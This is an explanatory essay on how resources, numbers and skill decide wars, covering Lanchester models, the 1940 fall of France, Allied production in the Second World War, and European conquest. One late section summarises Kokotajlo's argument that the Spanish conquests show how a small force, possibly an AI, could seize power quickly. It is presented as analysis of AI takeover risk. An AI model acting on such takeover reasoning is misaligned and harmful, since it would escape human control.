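The operations researcher J. H. Engel tested the square law in *A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (1954), using records of the American landing on Iwo Jima in 1945. The equations closely reproduced the daily decline in American strength. This fit is weaker support than it seems, because Engel had daily figures for only the American side and chose the two killing rates to match them. Jerome Bracken had daily figures for both sides in *Lanchester Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1995), a study of the German offensive of December 1944, and found that the linear law fitted best. If the linear law holds for most large battles, a two-to-one advantage in numbers is worth only a two-to-one advantage in quality.

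The linear law still implies that the stronger side always wins. Real battles have upsets, so a formula that predicts winners needs either the ratio form with a finite m or the difference form. The military historian Trevor Dupuy provided some evidence on the shape of the curve by comparing Allied and German forces in the Second World War. According to Hirshleifer, Dupuy's curves were generally steepest near equal forces, and Dupuy attributed the small displacement from equality to the greater effectiveness of German units. The difference form is steepest exactly at equality, but the ratio form is also steepest close to equality if m is large. With m at 5, its steepest point comes when a side has 92% of its opponent's strength, so Dupuy's curves cannot distinguish between the two forms.

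Hwang (2009), in *Contest Success Functions*, noted that economists had no consensus about whether the ratio or the difference form was more plausible. The paper used battles in seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War to estimate a general formula that includes both forms as limiting cases. A chapter that Skaperdas (2011) co-wrote for a handbook on the economics of conflict lists reasons why such estimates are difficult, including poor data, changes in the relationship over time, and endogeneity, which here means that the size of a force depends partly on the expected result. If a general sends 30,000 men against a strong position and 10,000 against a weak one, numbers may seem to make little difference even where they were essential.

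The battle data therefore show that the larger side does not always win, and they are consistent with a smooth curve that is steep near equal strength. They do not settle whether the outcome depends on the ratio of the two sides' strengths or the difference between them, and they do not give one value of m for all wars. The ratio form is easier to use across contests of very different sizes, because its predictions do not change when both armies are ten times larger.

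In *On the Production of Victory*, Rotte and Schmidt (2002) studied what should count as strength in war. They treated combat success as a product of material and non-material factors, much as an economist treats a factory's output, and applied this approach to battles from 1600 to 1973. Their results went against the emphasis on technology in other recent work.

### Predicting who wins wars

A country's wealth matters in war only if it can turn that wealth into forces, so national resources predict victory less reliably than strength on the battlefield does. Ludvík (2015), in *The Poverty of Statistics*, compared great powers in nine conflicts over 160 years. The side that spent more on its armed forces before the war won six of the nine, and the side with the larger peacetime army won four. With only nine cases, the bigger spender would win six or more about a quarter of the time even if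 spending made no difference.

Peacetime figures can also measure the wrong thing. In the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, which Ludvík discusses, Prussia and its German allies quickly called up trained reservists and put more men in the field than France. A prewar count of full-time soldiers missed most of that advantage.

Researchers often measure power with an index that combines military spending, military personnel, energy use, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. The capability ratio compares two countries on this index. *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) finds that the ratio is "barely better than random guessing" at predicting the outcomes of militarized disputes, which include threats and clashes short of full-scale war. A new measure, built from the same data with machine learning, improved on guessing by about ten times as much,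 so the data held useful information that the ratio missed. But because the ratio's improvement was so small, the new measure may still leave most outcomes unexplained.

The political scientist Michael Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that the usual measures of a country's resources don't deduct what it must spend to feed, govern and protect its people. Suppose one country has 100 million people who each produce $2,000 a year, and another has 10 million who each produce $15,000. The first has the larger economy, at $200 billion against $150 billion. But if each person needs $1,500 to live on, the first country has $50 billion to spare and the second has $135 billion.

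Beckley approximates net resources by multiplying GDP by GDP per person, which puts the second country about 5.6 times ahead. He found that this measure predicts the winners of past wars and disputes better than gross measures do. In earlier work on hundreds of battles between 1898 and 1987, he found that the more economically developed side consistently outfought the poorer one, soldier for soldier. Culture and education no longer predicted success once he took development into account.

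A poor measure of power also makes resources look less important than they are. Suppose m is 2 and one side has twice as many men as the other. An unmeasured difference in quality makes the larger side's true strength equally likely to be eight times its opponent's or half of it. That side wins 98% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second, or 59% on average. A researcher who saw only the two-to-one ratio would estimate m at about 0.5. A weak link between measured resources and victory therefore does not show that a true advantage in fighting strength matters little.

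### Numbers and skill

The best-known account of what the measures miss is *Military Power* (2004), by Stephen Biddle, a scholar of military affairs. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) explains that he sorted existing theories of victory into those that emphasise numbers, technology or force employment, meaning how an army uses its people and weapons. Biddle argued that force employment had mattered more than numbers or technology in twentieth-century land warfare.

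By 1914, firepower had made moving in large groups across open ground suicidal. Biddle argues that armies survived by adopting what he calls the modern system. Soldiers spread out, use cover and move in small units while others keep the enemy under fire, and infantry, tanks and artillery work together. Commanders arrange defences in depth, hold reserves behind the front and concentrate forces where they intend to attack. An army that does this well is much less exposed to superior weapons, while one that cannot loses men and equipment before it can benefit from its numbers. Many states cannot use the system because it demands complex skills and difficult political and social choices.

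Biddle tested the idea with three battles, statistical data and computer simulations. As the Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, a review of the book, notes, he chose battles that seemed to favour explanations based on numbers or technology:

- In Operation Michael in 1918, German troops broke through a trench front that both sides had failed to break for years.
- In Operation Goodwood in 1944, British forces failed to break out of Normandy despite a large advantage in tanks and aircraft, against a deep German defence.
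- In Operation Desert Storm in 1991, an American-led coalition defeated Iraq with very few losses. Experts who relied on counts of weapons and troops had expected far more. Even the closest forecast of American casualties was more than twice the actual number, and most were over ten times too high.

These three battles show that an advantage in equipment can fail and that forecasts based on equipment can be badly wrong, but they cannot show how often this happens. Beckley also objected to a statistical test in which Biddle checked whether material superiority predicts casualty ratios. Those ratios measure how well soldiers fight, but large armies often win while losing more men. Beckley cites a Finnish saying that each Finnish soldier is worth ten Russians, which leaves open what happens when the eleventh Russian arrives. Under the linear law, the eleventh Russian tips the balance. Under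 the square law, the fourth is enough, because a tenfold advantage in quality offsets a numerical advantage of only about 3.2 to one.

The two explanations overlap, since richer countries can usually afford both better training and better weapons. According to a 2005 review of *Military Power*, Biddle's theory means that force employment matters about as much as numbers and technology. That interpretation is easier to reconcile with Beckley's results than the claim that force employment matters more.

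The war in Ukraine since 2022 gives some support to both views. In the year before the invasion, Russia spent roughly ten times as much as Ukraine on its armed forces. Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* that Russian troops outnumbered the defenders north of Kyiv by about twelve to one. Russia still failed to take the city and withdrew from the area within six weeks. Its commanders had kept the plan so secret that many units were unprepared for serious fighting.

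In *Back in the Trenches* (2023), Biddle argued that later results also depended heavily on how each side fought. Ukrainian troops broke through a thinly held Russian line near Kharkiv in September 2022. The following summer, they had more Western tanks but made little progress against deep minefields and trenches with reserves behind them. Resources still limited what skill could achieve. In the summer of 2022, Russia gained ground in eastern Ukraine mainly by firing many more shells, and Ukraine relied on other countries for much of its ammunition. Because of that outside supply, the pre-war budgets greatly overstated Russia's advantage in the resources the two sides went on to use.

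## Germany's victory in 1940 and the Allied war of production

The Allies had more resources than Germany, but they lost France in six weeks in 1940 and did not win the war until five years later. Mark Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, divides the war into two phases. In the first, which lasted until late 1941 or 1942 depending on the region, Germany and Japan used surprise, speed and fighting skill to win a series of victories over richer opponents. In the second, the war became one of attrition, and the Allies won because they could replace their losses and their enemies could not.

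The Allies' initial lead was modest. In 1939, Britain and France together had about 1.2 times the GDP of Germany and Austria. A wider count for 1938 adds the British and French empires, Poland and Czechoslovakia to the Allied side, and Italy, Japan and their colonies to the German side. This gives a ratio of 1.4 to one, but much of the difference came from poor colonies where people consumed most of what they produced. The Soviet Union and the United States entered the war only in 1941.

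### The campaign of May and June 1940

The two sides had armies of about the same size in the west, and the Allies had more tanks and nearly twice as many guns.

| | Allies | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | about 3.3 million | about 3.3 million |
| Artillery guns | 13,974 | 7,378 |
| Tanks | 3,894 | 2,493 |
| Aircraft | under 2,935 | 5,638 |

The figures for guns and tanks come from the History Learning Site, whose tank count covers only the French and British armies. Half of the French guns dated from the First World War. Germany led only in aircraft, and its total includes transport planes. More than half of the German tanks were light models armed with machine guns or a 20 mm cannon. Spivak (1997) notes in a review of *Blitzkrieg-Legende* that the French B tank, with its 75 mm and 47 mm guns, outclassed them.

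On 10 May, one German army group invaded the Netherlands and northern Belgium. The Allies had expected an attack there and sent many of their best mobile divisions north to meet it. Seven of Germany's ten armoured divisions drove through the Ardennes, a hilly forest in southern Belgium and Luxembourg, towards a weakly held part of the French front. French commanders did not expect a large armoured force to get through the forest quickly. The roads were so crowded that on 13 May the German columns stretched back 250 km. Spivak argues that Allied aircraft could have destroyed much of the armoured force if they had spotted the jam.

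German infantry crossed the river Meuse at Sedan in rubber boats on 13 May while bombers attacked the French artillery. Engineers then built bridges for the tanks. Other divisions crossed further north. Allied aircraft attacked the bridges the next day and suffered heavy losses. Overall, the Allies had about four times as many medium and heavy anti-aircraft guns as Germany, according to HistoryNet, but Germany had massed its own guns at the crossings.

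General Heinz Guderian, who commanded the corps at Sedan, turned west towards the English Channel without waiting for the infantry to catch up. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, his superior, Ewald von Kleist, wanted him to halt and secure the bridgehead but let him continue for another 24 hours, in which he advanced 80 km. On 17 May, Colonel Charles de Gaulle attacked the German flank at Montcornet with more than 200 tanks. He drove the Germans back at first but had little support and had to retreat under air attack.

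On 20 May, the tanks reached the coast near Abbeville, more than 200 km from Sedan, and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium. Hitler approved a halt order on 24 May, which gave the Allies time to organise an evacuation. Ships took about 338,000 soldiers from Dunkirk to Britain. France signed an armistice on 22 June. Germany lost 839 tanks in the campaign, about a third of those it had at the start.

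The German army made decisions much faster than the French. HistoryNet's *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, a 2006 review of a history of the campaign, reports that German units typically acted on orders within minutes, while the French rarely took less than two or three days to act. The Germans had at least twelve times as many trained radio operators. General Maxime Weygand, who took over the French army mid-campaign, had one telephone at his headquarters, and its operator went to lunch from noon to two.

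Delays of this length were disastrous because the Germans were advancing about 30 km a day. If French troops began a counterattack two days after their general ordered it, the Germans were already 60 km further on. The French had also divided many of their tanks among infantry units. The New York Journal of Books review of Lloyd Clark's *Blitzkrieg*, a history of the campaign, mentions several moments when massed French tanks could have disrupted or stopped the advance. Like the divided army in the Lanchester example, the Allies fought as separate forces, although their total strength was at least equal to Germany's.

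### Whether Germany had planned a lightning war

Karl-Heinz Frieser (2022), a German military historian and former army officer, argues in *Blitzkrieg-Legende*, first published in 1995, that Germany's victory in 1940 was a gamble that happened to work. The word *Blitzkrieg*, or "lightning war", suggests instead that Germany had a reliable method for beating richer countries before they could arm. If it did, a lead in resources is much less secure.

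According to Frieser, German leaders expected battles lasting years, as in the First World War, and prepared the army and the economy for them. Most staff officers thought Germany had poor long-term prospects against Britain and France, because those countries controlled the seas and had rich overseas empires. Germany staked everything on one operation, the thrust through the Ardennes, because no one had a better answer to this problem. The high command changed or postponed the attack 29 times before settling on 10 May. The Germans hardly ever used the word *Blitzkrieg*, which became popular only after the victory, as an explanation for it.

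Harrison's figures on the German economy support Frieser. Germany spent 23% of its national income on the war in 1939, 40% in 1940 and 52% in 1941. Britain spent 44% in 1940 and 53% in 1941. The two countries were therefore spending similar shares by 1940, although earlier historians had thought that Germany mobilised lightly because it counted on short campaigns.

Frieser's critics mostly object to his emphasis on luck. A reply in the Quarterly Review argues that chance can't explain so many successes in a row, because the army trained its officers to use initiative, and Guderian had set out his ideas on massed tanks in a 1937 book. The essay also cites a memorandum of 9 October 1939 in which Hitler warned that a long war would endanger Germany's supplies of food and raw materials. He wanted the tanks to keep moving and break through at weak points. The essay openly praises Hitler's judgement,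 which is a reason for caution, but the memorandum does show that he wanted a short war. This doesn't contradict Frieser, since Hitler could have hoped for a quick victory while the economy prepared for a long war.

Training and initiative explain why the Germans could exploit an opening at Sedan. But the plan also needed the Allies to send their best divisions north and not attack the traffic jam in the Ardennes, which German training could not guarantee. HistoryNet's reviewer accepts that there was no lightning-war strategy, but says that a campaign based on surprise, daring and top speed "kind of sounds like blitzkrieg to me". *Fall Gelb & the German Blitzkrieg of 1940*, a study by US Army major Richardson, concludes that the campaign was not a major breakthrough in planning large military operations.

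Germany planned a quick victory when it invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Weapons and Warfare quotes Frieser's judgment that the campaign in France was an improvised lightning war that succeeded, while the one in Russia was a planned lightning war that failed. German officers had much the same training in both campaigns, so skill alone cannot explain the different outcomes.

### The war of production

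Harrison estimated the GDP of the great powers for each year of the war. His Allied total counts the United States and the Soviet Union from 1938, although they were not yet fighting.

| Year | Allied GDP ÷ Axis GDP | Soviet GDP ÷ German GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 1939 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 1940 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 1941 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 1942 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 1943 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 1944 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
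| 1945 | 5.0 | 1.1 |

The ratio for the countries actually at war was much worse for the Allies in 1940 and early 1941. After France surrendered, Britain was the only great power fighting Germany and Italy. At 1990 prices, its GDP in 1941 was $344 billion, while Germany, Austria, Italy and defeated France had a combined $715 billion. The British Empire narrowed this gap, but the Allies regained their lead in resources only when Germany attacked the Soviet Union and Japan attacked the United States.

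The best evidence of what the Allies did with their lead is a set of 1946 estimates of weapons and ammunition output by the economist Raymond Goldsmith, a former senior planner at the US War Production Board. Harrison (1988) reprints them in *Resource mobilization for World War II*. The estimates are in billions of dollars a year at 1944 American prices.

| Year | United States | Canada | Britain | Soviet Union | Germany | Japan |
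|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1935–39 (average) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 1940 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 1941 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 6 | 2 |
| 1942 | 20 | 1 | 9 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 3 |
| 1943 | 38 | 1.5 | 11 | 14 | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| 1944 | 42 | 1.5 | 11 | 16 | 17 | 6 |

In the five years before 1940, Germany made as many munitions as the four Allied countries in the table combined. This gave it a head start in weapons stocks, but the Allies could increase production much more. From 1935 to the end of 1941, Germany made about $24 billion worth of munitions and the United States $7.5 billion. By the end of 1943, the totals were $46 billion and $65.5 billion. The four Allied countries made 1.4 times as much as Germany and Japan combined in 1940 and 3.6 times as much in 1942.

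In 1942, the Allies' lead in munitions was much larger than their 2.1-to-one lead in GDP. One reason is that they spent a larger share of their military budgets on equipment. The United States spent $3.90 on munitions for every dollar of military pay, Britain the equivalent of $2.70, and the Soviet Union $2.60. Germany spent only about 90 cents, because it was using large numbers of soldiers to conquer and occupy territory. Some of the difference reflects the long-range naval and air power that Britain and the United States built. The Soviet Union did not aim for that kind of power, but it still spent far more on equipment relative to pay than Germany did.

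Production methods also mattered. American, British and Soviet factories made long runs of a few standard designs with interchangeable parts. German firms relied more on skilled craftsmen who continually improved their products, which kept output low and costs high. Germany moved towards mass production only in 1942 and 1943, and its output then doubled in two years. From 1942 to 1944, the Allied great powers built 184,200 tanks to the Axis powers' 39,600, and 2.6 times as many combat aircraft.

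Harrison thinks the Allies needed this margin because German and Japanese forces fought better, man for man, for much of the war. By his count, British and American forces built up an advantage of about three to one in 1942 and 1943 before they invaded France. The Soviet army could win with a smaller advantage because its fighting skill improved during the war.

### Why richer countries mobilised more

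A large economy helps in war only if the government can shift output from civilian to military use. *Why the Rich Won* (Harrison, 2004) argues that richer countries could move a larger share of their output into war, and could do so faster. It compares 14 cases from the two world wars, measuring the share of national income each government moved into public or military spending in its first full year of fighting. In its statistical model, a country with twice the income per person moved about 19 percentage points more. In the same model, countries separated from Europe by an ocean moved about 18 points less.

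Harrison attributes the difference mostly to farming. In poorer countries, much of the population grew food mainly for themselves and sold the rest to buy cloth, tools and other manufactured goods. When war came, the army took young men and horses from the farms. Factories switched to weapons, so peasants could no longer buy much with their earnings, and they sold less food. Prices in the towns rose, and governments made matters worse by paying farmers a low fixed price. Townspeople went hungry even where the country still had enough food. Harrison thinks this process helped to break Russia, Austria-Hungary and finally Germany in the First World War.

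British and American farmers grew more when their governments paid them higher prices. Expansion was easier in Britain because farming had shrunk to a small part of the economy, which left plenty of unused land, and each farm worker produced a lot. Richer countries also had better railways, tax offices and statistics, which made it easier to find resources and direct them to the war. Mistakes did them less harm as well. Germany in 1917 and the United States in 1942 both began building factories that they lacked the coal, steel or workers to run. This waste added to an economic collapse in Germany but was a minor loss for the United States.

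The Soviet Union was the great exception among poor countries, most of which collapsed under heavy attack, as China's economy did after Japan invaded in 1937. Soviet income per person in 1938 was only about 40% of Germany's. Yet military spending rose from 17% of national income in 1940 to 61% in 1942, which more than doubled the resources going to the war even though GDP fell by a third. Harrison attributes this to central control, particularly over collective farms, where officials could take grain to feed the army and factory workers first and leave peasants to live on the rest.

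The evidence for the general rule is suggestive but thin. With only 14 cases, a few countries can have a large effect on the result. The model gives the Soviet Union its own variable, so it fits that case automatically and can't test the explanation. In a similar comparison of growth in total output, the effect of income disappeared once Harrison also allowed for distance from the fighting. The richer countries were often the farthest away, so the data can't fully separate the two advantages.

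### Time and space to mobilise

According to Harrison, economic size mattered only after an attack had failed to win the war at once. Germany nearly defeated France in 1914, but the French and British stopped its army at the Marne, and the war lasted four more years. The Allies' advantage in prewar GDP grew from 2.9 to one in November 1914 to 4.6 to one in November 1918, mostly because the United States and other countries joined them. The Allies eventually mobilised 41 million soldiers against 26 million. In 1940, Germany faced the same main opponents, but the French army didn't stop its advance, so a similar economic advantage didn't affect the campaign's outcome.

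France had little time to make up for its slow start in rearming. In 1938, Germany spent about a sixth of its national income on its armed forces and Britain 7%, and French preparations were similarly limited. The eight months between the declaration of war and the German attack helped France, but they also helped Germany, which used them to repair weaknesses in its army. France also had little space. Sedan is just over 200 km from Paris and not much farther from the Channel, so a single breakthrough there threatened the capital and separated the best Allied divisions from the rest of France.

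The sea gave Britain and the United States the protection that France lacked. Germany could not invade Britain without controlling the air and the Channel, and British factories raised munitions output from $3.5 billion in 1940 to $11 billion in 1943. Britain also used its command of the seas to import food, fuel and weapons. Germany could not reach American factories, which took about two years to raise munitions output from $1.5 billion to $20 billion. No country bordering Germany could have counted on having that much time.

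The Soviet Union had no sea to protect it, but it could lose a huge area of land and still fight. In 1941 and 1942, Germany and its allies occupied 1.9 million square kilometres of Soviet territory, about three and a half times the area of France, where some 85 million people had lived before the war. The Soviet government moved factories east, out of the invaders' reach. The Soviet army stopped the Germans outside Moscow in December 1941, and Harrison regards this battle, like the Marne in 1914, as the point where economic strength began to count.

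Germany gained only part of the resources of the countries it conquered. France's GDP fell from $199 billion in 1939 to $130 billion in 1941 and $93 billion in 1944. Germany took between 30% and 40% of French output, which in 1941 equaled roughly a tenth of Germany's own GDP. It got far less from the poorer farming regions of eastern Europe, although it had invaded them partly for their food. The early victories deprived the Allies of France's resources but gave Germany much less than the Allies lost.

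### How far output explains the result

The economic explanation is weakest on the eastern front, where most of the German army fought until 1944. The Soviet economy was smaller than Germany's from 1941 to 1944, by about a third in 1942. The Soviet Union still produced more munitions than Germany in 1942, and nearly four times as many tanks, because its government forced a larger share of output into the war. Harrison acknowledges that, judged by size and income alone, the Soviet Union should have lost in 1942. If Germany had defeated the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States would still have had about 1.8 times the Axis powers' GDP, but Germany could have moved most of its army west.

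The historian Richard Overy argued in *Why the Allies Won* (1995) that the Allied victory was not inevitable. He wrote that no rational observer in early 1942 would have guessed the outcome. The Allies also had to improve their tactics, hold their coalition together and keep their people willing to fight. Harrison replies that morale and leadership mattered, but that both sides tended to learn from defeat until they were roughly equal in these respects, so resources decided the outcome. This seems plausible for the later years of the war, but it assumes that the weaker army survives long enough to learn, and the French army did not. A two-to-one lead in resources is also less secure than it sounds, because the weaker side still has a real chance under the ratio form of the contest formula unless m is high.

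Phillips O'Brien accepts that production mattered but disagrees about how it won the war. In *How the War Was Won* (2015), he argues that the famous land battles destroyed only a small share of what Germany and Japan made. Both countries put most of their weapons production into the air and sea war. Allied aircraft and ships did more damage by bombing factories, cutting off fuel and raw materials, and destroying equipment on its way to the front. Harrison's figures show why a single battle made little difference. Germany built 10,700 tanks and self-propelled guns in 1943, about 29 a day, so it could replace a loss of 300 in about ten days.

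If O'Brien is right, the Allies' lead in resources grew partly because they used their surplus to lower the enemy's output. The totals in the production tables therefore already include some of the effects of the fighting, which makes a country's final output a poor measure of the resources it brought to the war. The prewar figures avoid this problem but show a smaller Allied lead.

In *Britain's War Machine* (2011), David Edgerton questions how close the Allies came to losing in 1940. He argues that after the fall of France, Britain was still a rich industrial power with a vast trading network, an empire and a strong navy, rather than a weak country standing alone. By Harrison's count, Britain built 8,600 combat aircraft in 1940 and Germany built 6,600, although Goldsmith estimates that Germany's total munitions output was well above Britain's. In Edgerton's account, Germany's victory in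 France overturned the Allied lead on land in western Europe but left much of the Allies' advantage elsewhere intact.

Harrison limits his claims to 1914 to 1945. Before then, most economies were too poor for governments to spend half of national income on war, because nearly everyone had to work to feed and clothe the population. After 1945, nuclear weapons allowed a small rich country or a large poor one to acquire devastating force for a few billion dollars, and neither side could expand its factories in a war that ended in days.

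## Gunpowder, and how small European forces defeated large states

Gunpowder took centuries to change warfare, whereas nuclear weapons made great destructive power cheap within a few years. China used gunpowder first but did not keep its lead. Its armies were using gunpowder weapons in the 900s, while guns appeared in Europe only in the early 1300s. In 1380, the Ming dynasty ordered that one soldier in ten carry a gun. But when Britain went to war with China in 1839, Chinese weapons were so far behind that the British won with very few battle deaths of their own.

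### How China lost its lead

The historian Tonio Andrade thinks Europe pulled ahead twice. *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), Imperial & Global Forum's review of his book of the same name, dates the first, smaller gap to the late 1400s, when European armies introduced what Andrade calls the "classic gun". It fired iron balls, was easier to load and had a longer barrel, which gave the burning powder more time to push the ball. As a result, these guns could destroy fortifications as well as kill people.

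Chinese guns stayed much lighter. Andrade attributes this to the walls of Chinese cities, according to a Reed College article on his work. The walls were earthen and far more massive than those of European castles, and artillery could do little to them, so gunmakers concentrated on weapons for shooting at people.

China closed the first gap by copying European weapons. Bookish Asia, a book review site, quotes Andrade's account of the Ming adopting Portuguese cannon in the early 1500s, arquebuses (early muskets) in the mid-1500s, and advanced Western artillery in the 1600s. He calls the period from about 1550 to 1700 "the Age of Parity" and points to Chinese victories over the Dutch and the Russians. These victories are weaker evidence of parity than they seem, because the European forces were small. Zheng Chenggong attacked the Dutch on Taiwan in 1661 with more than ten times as many men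 as the garrison had, and still needed nine months to take its main fort.

The second and much larger gap opened after about 1750. Andrade counted wars and found that China and Europe fought at roughly the same rate from 1300 to 1750. China then entered what he calls "the great Qing peace", while European states kept fighting each other and improving their weapons. By his dating, China fell from rough equality to complete inferiority in less than 150 years.

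### Hoffman's tournament model

The economic historian Philip Hoffman offers a more formal explanation in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), using a model from his article *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (2012). Two rulers compete for a prize worth P, which may be territory, trade or glory. A ruler who fights pays a fixed cost b to set up an army, then a cost c for each unit of military resources. The cost c depends on politics, and is lower for a ruler who can tax easily than for one who risks a revolt.

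Each ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the resources that the two commit, which is the ratio form of the contest formula with m = 1. If each ruler chooses the best reply to the other, their total resources are

z<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub> = P/(c<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub>)

and ruler 2's expected gain is

P·(c<sub>1</sub>/(c<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub>))² − b

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the fixed cost is 10.

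| Cost per unit, ruler 1 | Cost per unit, ruler 2 | Total resources if both fight | Ruler 2's expected gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 15 | war |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 15 | war on twice the scale |
| 1 | 3 | 25 | −3.75 | ruler 2 stays out |

Hoffman assumes that armies learn by fighting, so in his model larger wars bring faster improvement. Each unit of resources used in war is a trial that may produce a better weapon or tactic, and both sides can adopt the best one before the next war. Existing knowledge limits how much they can improve. If the possible improvements range evenly from nothing to that limit, one trial yields half of the possible gain on average, four yield 80%, and nine yield 90%. Progress would therefore slow unless science raised the limit, as it did in the nineteenth century.

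The last row of the table shows how a head start can undermine itself. A ruler who can raise resources much more easily than anyone else faces no challenger, so he fights fewer wars and learns less. His lead is safe until he meets an outsider who has learned more by fighting rivals of equal strength.

For rulers to keep improving gunpowder weapons, Hoffman's model requires four conditions to hold together:

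- They fight often, which requires a valuable prize, a low fixed cost and rivals of similar strength.
- They spend heavily on war because raising resources costs them little politically.
- They use gunpowder weapons a great deal, instead of relying on older ones such as mounted archers.
- They can easily adopt improvements, including those their enemies make.

A review of *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* in the journal Insight Turkey quotes Hoffman's conclusion that Western Europe met all four conditions continuously from 1400. China failed several of them. Another review, written for economic historians, reports that Chinese taxes were low and that defending against nomads left less money for the navy. Muskets and cannon were of limited use against horsemen who could ride away across the steppe. A summary of the book on the personal site heltaher gives Hoffman's estimate that 97% of the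 Chinese emperors' wars were against nomads. Japanese armies became expert with muskets in the sixteenth century but had few wars to learn from after the country unified in the early 1600s.

By Andrade's count, China was at war about as often as Europe until 1750, which conflicts with any version of this argument that relies only on how often people fought. Hoffman can reply that wars against nomads taught Chinese armies less about guns. Both historians think China stagnated once it stopped fighting enemies with similar weapons, but Hoffman thinks it fell behind much earlier than Andrade does. Hoffman's model is also hard to test, because he built it to explain an outcome he already knew, and Western Europe is only one case.

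### The dispute over the military revolution

Historians call the changes in European warfare between about 1450 and 1750 the "military revolution", an idea whose best-known defender is Geoffrey Parker. Heavy guns could knock down tall medieval walls, so European towns built low, thick ones with projecting corners from which defenders could fire along the walls. An attacker might need months and a very large army to take such a town. As Kinkel (2019) explains in a review of Jason Sharman's *Empires of the Weak*, rulers then needed larger and better-trained armies, and more officials to manage them.

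On this view, the same changes made conquest overseas possible. Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008) summarise the thesis as saying that Europe's military and naval advantage often made expansion both possible and profitable, without any general moral or material superiority. But they add that only the artillery fortress helped Europeans everywhere. A few hundred men behind modern walls, with ships to supply them, could hold a port against a much larger army. According to H-France, a site that reviews books on French history, Hoffman argues that constant war in Europe eventually fuelled private expeditions abroad.

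Sharman, a political scientist, argues in *Myths of military revolution* that this explanation fails because European expeditions overseas lacked the large drilled armies, and the officials to manage them, that made up the revolution in Europe. Before the industrial age, he says, Europeans expanded by finding local allies and above all by deferring to powerful Asian and African states. The Portuguese, for instance, settled at Macau in the 1550s with Chinese permission and paid rent. In 1686 the English East India Company went to war with the Mughal empire, which ruled most of India. The company lost, asked for pardon and paid a fine.

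The pattern of territorial control supports Sharman on Asia and Africa. StrategyPage, a military history site, notes his point that Western Europeans created large land empires only in the Americas in this period, while the Ottomans, Mughals and Chinese were building huge ones. Resenha Crítica's *The First World Empire*, a review of a book on Portugal's wars, puts the area that European states controlled before industrialisation at roughly a third of the world's land. By 1914, according to Hoffman's interview in History News Network's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, they had conquered 84%. More than half of the total therefore came after steamships, rifles and machine guns had widened the gap. Sharman's argument is less convincing at sea, where European gunships gave small expeditions an advantage. It also doesn't explain how a few hundred men could overthrow the largest states in the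 Americas.

### Kokotajlo's three conquests

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo used the American conquests and a Portuguese campaign to argue that a small force can quickly conquer large parts of the world even if it starts with a tiny fraction of the world's resources. He wrote the post for the research group AI Impacts to make a point about how AI might take power. He warned that he was not a historian and based his account on Wikipedia.

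| | Mexico | Peru | Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
| Europeans | about 500 at landing in 1519 | 168 in 1532 | usually about 1,000, from 1506 |
| Main opponent | Aztec empire, with several million people | Inca empire, which was larger | port cities and nearby states |
| Epidemic | during the war | before Pizarro arrived | no major role |
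| Weapons gap | steel, horses and guns, all new to the Aztecs | the same | better ships, similar guns |
| Result | the whole empire, until 1821 | the whole empire, though resistance lasted until 1572 | a chain of ports, some held for centuries |

Cortés destroyed his ships after landing so that his men could not retreat, and marched inland to the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán. The city stood on an island in a lake and had over 200,000 people. On the way he fought the Tlaxcalans, enemies of the Aztecs, and then allied with them. The emperor Moctezuma let him into the city, and Cortés took him hostage and tried to govern through him. In 1520, the Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and added the survivors to his army, but the people of Tenochtitlán rose against the Spaniards that summer and drove them out with heavy losses.

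Cortés returned a year later and won. Macmillan's *Ways of the World with Sources*, a history textbook, gives fewer than 1,000 Spaniards in the final assault and many times that number of Tlaxcalans. Kokotajlo gives 80,000 to 200,000 native allies against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. On these figures, Spaniards were about 1% of their own side, and the two armies may have been similar in size. Macmillan's *Making Historical Arguments* adds hundreds of thousands of passive allies, who helped by staying at home, and concludes that they prevented the Aztecs from making full use of their numbers.

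The defeat of 1520 shows how little Spanish equipment could do alone. More than 1,000 Spaniards were in the city with the same swords, horses and guns, but only a few thousand allies. By 1521 Cortés had a native army and 13 small sailing ships, which he had built to control the lake and cut off the city's food. But smallpox had also reached the city between the two battles and killed Moctezuma's successor, so we can't say how much of the difference came from the allies.

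In Peru, an epidemic, probably of smallpox, killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac several years before Pizarro's expedition, and two of his sons fought a civil war over the throne. The winner, Atahualpa, invited the Spaniards to meet him in the town of Cajamarca. They ambushed his unarmed or lightly armed attendants and captured him. He paid an enormous ransom in gold. According to Macmillan's textbook account, the Spaniards then executed him on invented charges.

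Orders in the Inca state came from the top, so capturing the emperor Atahualpa let Pizarro direct its officials, who kept obeying Atahualpa while he gave orders for the Spaniards. After Atahualpa's death, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, Pizarro again used internal conflicts to win local allies on the march to Cuzco, the Inca capital, which fell in 1533. Part of the Inca elite saw the Spaniards as liberators from the rival faction. The New York Journal of Books review of *Empires of the Weak* reports that the Spaniards had only a few cannon and basic muskets, and that most of the fighting was hand to hand.

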